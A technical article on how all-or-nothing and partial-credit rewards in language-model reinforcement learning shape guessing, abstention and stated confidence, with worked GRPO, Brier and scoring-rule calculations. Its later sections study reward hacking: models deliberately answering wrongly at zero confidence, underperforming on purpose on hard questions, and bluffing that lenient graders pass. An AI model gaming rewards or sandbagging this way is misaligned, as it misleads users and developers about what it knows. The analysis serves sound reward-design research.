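# All-or-Nothing and Partial-Credit Rewards: What They Teach Language Models About Guessing, Hedging and Confidence

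## How rewards train a model, and how calibration is measured

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers people, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward is the rule that produces the score. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum with a known result or code with tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

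The simplest reward of this type gives one value to responses that fully meet the standard and a lower value to all others. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has used such an all-or-nothing, or binary, reward. They also criticize it for rewarding a lucky guess as much as an answer the model worked out, and an admission of ignorance as little as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading helps explain why models keep hallucinating, or confidently producing plausible falsehoods.

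Other rewards give partial credit for the share of a task that a response gets right, for an honest "I don't know", or for a well-judged statement of confidence. What a model learns from any of them about guessing and holding back depends on both the scores and the algorithm that uses them to update the model.

### From a score to a change in the model

A training prompt might ask for the year in which two small states signed a treaty. The model writes several responses, which differ because the sampling is partly random. A checker compares each response with the known year and scores it. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below an expected level. Finally, it updates the model to make the words of responses with a positive advantage more probable and the words of responses with a negative advantage less probable.

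Where does the expected level come from? An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network and compares the responses to one prompt with one another:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes four responses about the treaty and only the first has the right year, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, which puts the right response 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The squared distances average 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. (*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squared distances by the number of responses, as here. Dividing by one fewer, the usual method for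 a sample, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) A clipping rule limits how much the model can gain in one update by changing the probability of any word.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes training in which the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps. Its reward added a score for accuracy to a score for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, so the total could take more than two values, even though this is a standard example of all-or-nothing scoring.

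If all four responses are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all four are right. Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero in these cases, so *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and university partners, discards these prompts and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both right and wrong responses.

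The usual argument for partial credit is that it lets a model learn from a prompt even when every attempt fails. If four programs pass 2, 5, 5 and 8 of ten tests, an all-or-nothing reward scores them all 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Scoring them by the share of tests passed gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, which the model can learn from. However, the program that passes eight tests isn't necessarily closer to a correct one.

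Because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, it ignores the absolute size of the scores. An all-or-nothing reward of +1 and −1 produces the same advantages as one of 1 and 0. If three responses abstain for a score of 0 and the fourth is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the designer set the penalty for errors at 1 or at 10. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as silently replacing the designed penalty. Dividing by the spread also gives extra weight to lopsided groups, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A single right response among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, while each right response in an evenly split group gets 1. The same division can distort the probabilities of a model that is learning to forecast.

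Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training. DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by 0.001 and updated the reference copy every 400 steps. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that training for long reasoning has to move the model far from where it started.

### Four families of reward

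The table gives the score each family assigns to four kinds of response. A "half-right" response could be, for example, a program that passes half of its tests.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Half-right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | usually 0, sometimes 1 | 0 |
| Three-valued | 1 | −1, or another penalty | 0 | usually the same as wrong |
| Credit for parts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
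| Correctness plus a confidence score, at 90% confidence | 0.99 | −0.81 | no score of its own | −0.81 |
| Correctness plus a confidence score, at 10% confidence | 0.19 | −0.01 | no score of its own | −0.01 |

The last two rows use the formula of Damani and colleagues. The model writes an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated probability and that 1 or 0. At a stated probability of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.9² = −0.81. An "I don't know" matches no reference answer, so it counts as wrong and earns at most 0, which requires a stated probability of 0.

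Three-valued rewards, which some papers call ternary, differ in how heavily they penalise errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses an adjustable penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that penalising errors and giving credit for abstention are the same rule on different scales. A penalty of 3 for an error creates the same incentives as 75% credit for abstaining, and in both cases answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

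The abstention column matters when comparing experiments, because two rewards can both be "binary" and treat "I don't know" in opposite ways. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else, including abstentions. Most two-valued schemes resemble this one. But *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole response with documents from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore receives a 1, because it contradicts nothing in the documents.

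If one of the three failures among the four responses about the treaty is an abstention, the group contains a right answer, an "I don't know" and two wrong years. Under the two-valued reward of Wei and colleagues, the abstention gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong years. Under the reward of Chen and colleagues, it gets +1, the same as the right answer. A model could therefore earn a perfect score under Chen and colleagues' reward by never answering. They rely on the KL penalty to preserve the correct answers that the model could already give, and they stop training if any benchmark of general usefulness falls by more than 10%.

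A three-valued reward scores an abstention between a correct answer and a wrong one. Under GRPO, whether this encourages abstention depends on the other responses in the group. Wei and colleagues consider a group of one abstention and one wrong answer. Their two-valued reward scores both −1, so the model learns nothing. The three-valued reward scores them 0 and −1, giving advantages of +1 and −1, so abstaining becomes more likely. If two correct answers are added to the group, the abstention falls below the average and has an advantage of −0.30. Training therefore tends to encourage abstention on questions the model mostly gets wrong and discourage it on questions the model mostly gets right.

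"Partial credit" is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean credit for parts of an answer, as when a program that passes six of ten tests earns 0.6. Some writers use it to mean credit for admitting ignorance, where an abstention might earn 75%. It can also mean credit for well-judged confidence, where a wrong answer is penalized 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence but only 0.01 if it stated 10%. A reward can offer any one of these without the others. For example, a reward based on the number of tests passed gives no credit to a model that admits it cannot write the program.

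Hedging, which here means protecting the expected score against error, also covers several behaviours. A model can abstain, answer with a lower stated confidence, or make the answer itself less specific by naming two candidates or replying more vaguely. Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. An exact-match checker marks "Sometime in autumn" as wrong, while a checker that looks only for contradictions would pass it if the true date fell in autumn. Stated confidence affects the score only if the reward includes a term for it.

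### Measuring confidence and error

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Stated confidence is the number the model writes in its response, which may differ from the probability the network assigns to the words of the answer.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. Lower values are better for both measures.

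Suppose a model gives ten answers, all at 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33.

If the model had written 60% each time, its Brier score would have been 0.24, the best score any single number could have given. More generally, if an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

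Stating the same confidence for all ten answers, whether 90% or 60%, would not help a user decide which ones to trust. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

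| Confidence stated on ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on the six right, 20% on the four wrong | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

The middle row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence scores are useless for telling good answers from bad. The last row has a fairly poor ECE because the model's confidence is not extreme enough at either end, yet its scores are by far the most informative of the three. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model knows when it is wrong. Reading the measures together can also show how a model assigns confidence. After training on correctness alone, Damani and colleagues' model answered 63% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these figures from a model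 that states close to 100% confidence in every answer.

Hallucination rate has several definitions. Wei and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of all responses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, count them as a share of only the responses that were not fully correct. For long texts, Chen and colleagues measure the share of individual factual claims that the evidence does not support.

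These choices change the hallucination rate a great deal. If a model faces 100 questions, gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 30% by the definition of Wei and colleagues and 50% by that of Jackson and colleagues, while 43% of the answers it gave are wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% at its high reasoning setting, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

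A model can also reduce its hallucination rate to zero by refusing to answer anything. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore insists on reporting coverage, the share of questions a model answers, alongside accuracy on those questions. A single combined score can still reward refusal. Jackson and colleagues rank models by an index that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstentions or partly correct answers. They calculated that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth out of 36.

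## Theory for a single answer: when guessing, abstaining or admitting doubt pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. The model can give that answer or abstain, and under some rewards it also states its confidence. Training pushes the model toward the choice with the highest expected score, so most of the theory compares expected scores. The checker marks the whole answer right or wrong, so a partly correct answer earns nothing for its correct parts. Partial credit here means credit for admitting ignorance and, when the model states its confidence, for stating it accurately.

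### The guessing threshold

Under an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p, while abstaining always receives 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining without assuming that the model can put a number on its chances. Their test-taker knows only that some response would score 1 and that abstentions score 0. If the list of plausible responses is finite, their chances of scoring 1 add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has some chance and beats abstaining. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about one time in 365, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with 0 for abstaining. The proof is trivial, as their 2025 preprint says, but it covers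 every model, including one that can search the web. When the search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than admitting it.

A three-valued reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer changes the comparison:

expected score for answering = p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only if p is above | Value of answering at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
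|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a slip for 3.)

A penalty for wrong answers raises the confidence at which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, but it can leave plenty of guessing. With L = 1, a model that follows the rule perfectly still answers when it is 51% sure, and it gets nearly half of those questions wrong. Preventing most errors takes a large penalty, which also makes the model withhold many correct answers.

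### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues apply the threshold to how developers test models as well as how they train them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades chat replies on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a hallucination. Because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by such scores, Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate benchmark for hallucination cannot do much good while all the main ones reward guessing.

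The argument is right that, between two models with the same knowledge, the one that guesses gets the higher accuracy. Its second claim, that models keep guessing because developers select for accuracy, is plausible but inferred from which benchmarks are popular. A survey of benchmarks can't show how much this selection has changed any particular model.

Their remedy, which they call an open rubric, is to include the scoring rule in the question. The preprint's version begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the penalty for a mistake, t ÷ (1 − t). At t = 0, the instruction is to make a best guess. Some exams for people already work this way, including India's JEE and the American Mathematics Competitions.

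Stating the penalty, rather than only applying it during training, helps because some errors do more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator, and no single value of L suits both. If the penalty varies but isn't stated, and the model can't infer it, the best the model can do is respond to the average. Suppose half the questions carry a penalty of 1 and half a penalty of 9. The average is 5, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds 83%, which is far too cautious for the first half and too bold for the second. When the penalty is stated, one model can follow the best policy at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call matching abstention to the stated threshold behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking for a confidence figure.

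The weakness, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model that behaves well when told the penalty may still have to infer it in ordinary use, and a test with hidden, context-specific penalties would measure that ability better. The three categories also don't cover a reply such as "I would guess 1842", which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention.

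### When abstaining scores as high as being right

Some rewards, such as that of Chen and colleagues, go further and give full marks for abstaining. Answering then earns p on average and abstaining earns 1, so abstaining is better whenever the model is less than certain, which puts the threshold t at 100%.

A KL penalty can change this, because it charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Write P₀(y) for the starting probability of response y, P(y) for the new probability and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is

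average reward − β × KL(P, P₀), where KL(P, P₀) = sum over y of P(y) × ln(P(y) ÷ P₀(y))

and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

P\*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms of this formula, which gives r(y) = β ln(P\*(y) ÷ P₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the quantity to maximise turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(P, P\*). The first term doesn't depend on P. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when P equals P\*, so P\* is the best choice.

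Suppose a model initially answers a question correctly 10% of the time, abstains 5% and answers wrongly 85%. Correct answers and abstentions both earn 1, so the formula multiplies both by the same factor, exp(1 ÷ β), and they keep their two-to-one ratio. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148, and the model ends up right 64% of the time, abstaining 32% and wrong 4%. Because the ratio is fixed, abstentions stay below a third of responses however small β gets.

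That result depends on the model being able to make right answers more likely without making wrong ones more likely too. Training can achieve this on a question it repeats many times, by teaching the model the answer. On a question it has never seen, the model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and then it can only choose how often to answer. Of its answers, 10 in 95 are right, so answering is worth 0.105 and abstaining is worth 1. Applying the same formula to those two options gives the right-hand column below.

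| Strength of KL penalty β | Right / abstain / wrong, if the model can pick out right answers | Right / abstain / wrong, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% / 5% / 85% | 10% / 5% / 85% |
| 1 | 22% / 11% / 68% | 9% / 11% / 79% |
| 0.5 | 38% / 19% / 43% | 8% / 24% / 68% |
| 0.2 | 64% / 32% / 4% | 2% / 82% / 16% |
| 0.1 | 67% / 33% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

In the right-hand column, the penalty only slows the model's shift toward always abstaining, and a modest change in β raises the abstention rate from 24% to nearly 100%. GRPO makes β harder to set because it divides scores by their spread, which differs from one question to the next. This has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by that spread.

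For a question this hard, a designer may want the model to abstain. Giving abstention full marks does harm on questions the model mostly gets right. If the model starts at 80% right, 5% abstaining and 15% wrong, and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, full marks for abstention at β = 0.1 raise the abstention rate to 20%. A three-valued reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer would cut the rate to below 0.01% at the same β.

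### Why honest confidence can be the best policy

A model has a third option if it can state a confidence c with its answer, because it can then answer and admit doubt at once. The reward can also depend on c. If the reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, the expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

With a correctness-only reward, f is always 1 and g is always 0, so the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states. A model that writes 99% next to every answer earns the same expected reward as it would by stating its confidence honestly. If a model trained this way becomes overconfident, the cause must therefore lie elsewhere, perhaps in its earlier habits or in side effects of the training.

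Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from correctness, as in the last two rows of the first table above. That makes f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². They prove that this reward favours both the honest number and the answer most likely to be right. The algebra is short:

p × (2c − c²) − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. If two candidate answers have a 60% and a 30% chance of being correct, giving the first with honest confidence earns 0.36 on average, and giving the second earns 0.09. Stating either 90% or 30% confidence in the first would lower its average reward to 0.27.

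An average reward of p² also gives a higher score to a model that can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. A model that is right 60% of the time and writes 60% every time averages 0.36. If it can recognise that half its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance, and writes those figures instead, it averages (0.81 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.45 with the same accuracy. The p² also rewards improvement more on questions the model already does well on. Going from 85% to 95% adds 0.18 and going from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02, whereas a correctness-only reward adds 0.10 in both cases.

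None of this gives the model a reason to abstain. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct, stated with 5% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.0025, while an "I don't know" that counts as wrong earns at most 0. Rewarding accurate confidence therefore produces a model that always answers and states low confidence when it is unsure. Whether this is better than abstaining depends on whether readers take that confidence into account.

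### When a deliberate error pays

The Brier penalty works here partly because of its size. Used alone, with no points for correctness, it gives an honest model an expected score of −p(1 − p). This is zero at both p = 0 and p = 100%, so a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the calibration error that some benchmarks report, which can be zero even for a model that hallucinates every time.

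Adding points for correctness helps only if there are enough of them. Otherwise, the model may answer wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer with low confidence scores better than an honest attempt. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure confidence reward hacking. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under five rewards. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores ln(0.1), or −2.30.

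| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score | Minus Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| Deliberate error at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

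With the doubled Brier penalty, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. With the log score, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%. Below these thresholds, the model scores higher by giving a nonsense answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

Tan and colleagues explain the problem by noting that a model can always perform below its ability. A model that would be right 60% of the time can imitate one that is right 20% of the time by trying on a third of its attempts and writing gibberish on the rest. If an honest model of lower ability would earn a higher reward, the abler model has a reason to answer some questions badly on purpose. The only way to prevent this is to use a reward whose value to an honest model never falls as p, its chance of being right, rises.

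Under the doubled Brier penalty, that value falls until p reaches 25% and then rises, but it stays negative until p reaches 50%. A model with a 10% chance of being right loses reward by getting slightly better, while one with a 40% chance gains from small improvements but would still earn more by giving up. This incentive to give up exists only on hard questions, so a model may give up on those and keep improving on the rest. A developer who watches overall accuracy could miss it.

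An "I don't know" at 0% confidence also gets a reward of 0, so the doubled Brier penalty acts much like a three-valued reward with a threshold of 50%. A designer might want this behavior where a wrong guess would spread a falsehood, and Tan and colleagues show how to place the turning point (25% in this example) wherever the designer likes. However, a made-up answer at 0% confidence gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance.

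### Which rewards are safe

Damani and colleagues show that the points for correctness must be at least S(p, right) − S(p, wrong) for every p, where S(p, right) and S(p, wrong) are the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer turns out right and wrong. For the Brier penalty, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p) ÷ p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

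In practice, the log score can be fixed. If the model can't state a confidence below 1%, the difference is at most ln 99, or about 4.6, so awarding 4.6 points for correctness is enough. Tan and colleagues did the equivalent by multiplying the log score by about 0.19 and setting a minimum confidence of 1 in 202.

They also prove a theorem that covers rewards in which the bonus for being right varies with the stated confidence. They call a reward weakly non-hackable if the honest number is always among the best choices and an honest model never loses by becoming more accurate. For f and g with continuous derivatives, a reward has this property for confidences between 0 and 1 exactly when three conditions hold:

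1. f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) = g′(c) ÷ c at every c. Call this common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. At confidences approaching zero, f is at least as large as g.

If h(c) is also negative everywhere, the honest number is the only best choice, and greater accuracy always raises the reward.

Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero at the honest number p gives the first condition, p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. The slope at any other stated number c is then (c − p) × h(c). When h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls after that. The third condition concerns the gain from being slightly more accurate, which is f(c) − g(c), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so the condition needs to be checked only there.

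Correctness minus Brier only just passes the check, because f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. With the doubled Brier penalty, f is −1 and g is 0, so a right answer at zero confidence earns less than a wrong one and the reward fails. The log score also fails, because f falls to minus infinity. The correctness-only reward passes, but h is zero throughout, meaning the stated confidence has no effect.

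### From abstention thresholds to scoring rules

Penalties for wrong answers and scores for confidence both discourage bluffing, and a confidence score is an average of such penalties over different thresholds. Suppose the threshold t is drawn at random after the model has written its answer and its confidence c. If c is at least t, the answer stands; otherwise it counts as an abstention. A model that states its true chance of being right gets the best decision at every threshold, so honesty is also best on average. Overstating that chance lowers the model's expected score only when t falls between the true chance and the stated one.

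Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training reward, after a model they had trained with the threshold written in the prompt paid it little attention. They rescaled the three values to +1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the threshold at t. With every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely, the answer stands with probability c, and the abstentions contribute the average of 2t − 1 over thresholds above c, which comes to c − c². The totals are

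right answer: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

These are the f and g for correctness minus the Brier score, so Damani and colleagues' reward equals the average a model would receive from users whose tolerance for error is spread evenly from none to total. A deliberate error gains nothing because an answer given with zero confidence almost never counts, so being wrong earns the same as abstaining.

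Different spreads of thresholds give different scores. Wu and colleagues also put most of the weight near 0 and near 1, for users who want either any guess at all or near-certainty, and got a version of the log score with limits on the stated confidence. The score also depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the penalty for a wrong answer is the original t ÷ (1 − t) and an abstention earns 0, evenly spread thresholds give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for an error grows without limit as c approaches 1.

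Tan and colleagues show that every average of this kind is weakly non-hackable, and that every weakly non-hackable reward is such an average plus a constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second. A designer's choice of scoring rule for confidence therefore also determines which users' thresholds matter most.

Much of this mathematics is older than language models. Tan and colleagues credit Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill, who in 1966 derived a general form for scores that favour honest probabilities. Their form is almost identical to the average over thresholds. Their paper also covered a fixed bonus for including the correct answer among several options, and a log score cut off at the extremes. In 1971, Leonard Savage gave further ways to represent proper scoring rules. The 2026 theorem adds a full account of the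 case with one answer and a bonus that may vary with confidence, including the requirement that a model should never gain by doing worse.

### Rewards that lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence

Under every safe reward with a negative h, the model does best by stating its honest confidence, but these rewards differ in how much they penalize a misstatement. Under correctness minus Brier, overstating by 20 points loses as much reward on average as understating by 20 points. Tan and colleagues built families of rewards that penalize the two unequally and arranged them on a spectrum. The size of h(c) sets the penalty for a misstatement at confidence c. If it is constant, the penalties are symmetrical. If it is larger at low confidences, understatement is penalized more, and if it is larger at high confidences, overstatement is.

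The table shows this for a model whose true chance of being right is 60%. The names with numbers come from Tan and colleagues, and the last row is the reward with c and c + ln(1 − c).

| Reward | Cost of stating 80% | Cost of stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
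| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The correctness-only reward favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. It sits at the overconfident end because the rewards that favor overconfidence approach it as their number grows. Near that end, the penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence are both almost zero, so training does little to correct a model's confidence.

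An ideal reasoner would ignore the lean. Even if it were unsure of its own chance of being right, it would do best under any of these rewards to state its average estimate of that chance. The lean matters for a model whose stated numbers are inaccurate, because such a model does better to err in the direction the reward penalizes less. The models trained by Tan and colleagues mostly tilted in the expected direction. A designer might prefer a reward that favors underconfidence for uses such as medical questions, where a confident error does the most harm.

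### What the proofs depend on

These results describe a model that knows p, a checker that makes no mistakes and training that reaches the best policy.

A written answer is either right or wrong, so p describes the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computing power, as Damani and colleagues point out. In training, p is in effect the share of right answers among questions that the model can't tell apart. If the model misjudges that share, it still applies the same thresholds, but to the wrong probability. With a penalty of 3, a model that believes it has an 80% chance of being right will answer, expecting to gain 0.20. If the true chance is 60%, it loses 0.60 on average. Training on many such questions should correct the belief, though no proof guarantees that the correction carries over to a different subject.

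If the checker makes mistakes, the model learns to predict the checker's verdict rather than whether the answer is right. Suppose the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has a 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 35.5% chance of passing, so the model earns the most on average by stating 35.5% confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes pass long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Such a grader encourages bluffing under any of these rewards.

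The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. A model that never abstains during training can't learn that abstaining would have earned a higher reward. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores, so it doesn't maximise the average reward that the proofs are about. This is one reason to leave the division out, as both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did. Imperfect training can also help the designer. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained with hackable rewards never learned to exploit them and stayed about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone.

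## Theory for tasks with several parts: which parts the reward pays for

A program has to pass many tests, and a long answer may make dozens of claims. The reward combines the verdicts on these tests or claims into one score, and how it combines them determines which improvements raise the score most. In this section, partial credit means credit for parts of an answer.

### What one more satisfied part is worth

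Suppose a response has m parts, and the model satisfies part i with probability pᵢ. Additive credit gives part i a weight wᵢ and scores the weighted share of parts satisfied:

expected additive reward = (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Each part has a fixed rate, its share of the total weight, however hard it is to satisfy. Conjunctive credit pays only if every part in the group holds. If the parts succeed or fail independently,

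expected conjunctive reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

The rate for a part is now the chance that all the other parts are correct, which is the product of their probabilities. The table shows this rate for three equally weighted parts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

| | Additive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Gain from raising an easy part by 10 points | 0.033 | 0.018 |
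| Gain from raising the hard part by 10 points | 0.033 | 0.081 |
| Reward left after giving up on the hard part | 0.600 | 0 |

A model that ignores the hard part keeps 90% of its reward under the sum and none under the conjunction. Under the conjunction, progress on the hard part is also worth 4.5 times as much as progress on an easy one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics for medical advice, gives the example of a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water. A sum can reward both equally, although the first takes clinical reasoning and the second is mostly learned in pretraining. This shows which points are easiest to earn, but it doesn't prove that training will lead a model to them.

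Conjunctive credit favours a hard part only when the model already gets the other parts right most of the time. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the rate for each hard part is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, below the 0.33 it would have under a sum. These calculations also assume that the parts are independent. Without that assumption, the model in the original example could get all three parts right in anywhere from 0% to 20% of its responses, depending on how much its successes on the different parts overlap.

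A designer can also mix the two rules by sorting a long checklist into groups, requiring every item within a group and adding up the groups' credit. The rate for a part is then its group's share of the total weight, multiplied by the chance that the rest of the group holds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. In urgent medical cases, these are ruling out dangers, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. Other items in a group can't make up for a missed one, but credit from other groups can still make up for a failed group. Requiring every item also doesn't penalize faults the checklist doesn't cover, such as burying the advice to call an ambulance, so each group has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the response commits a specified fault.

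Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that models often pursued the easier of two rewards whatever the weights, so giving the hard part a larger weight may not be enough. They recommend giving the easy reward only when the response meets the hard requirement. If the hard part has a probability of 0.2 and the easy part 0.9, and each is worth one point, the expected total is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38. Raising the hard part's probability by 10 percentage points then adds 0.19 to the total, while raising the easy part's by the same amount adds 0.02. In a plain sum, both would add 0.10. Unlike full conjunction, this rule still rewards a response that meets only the hard requirement.

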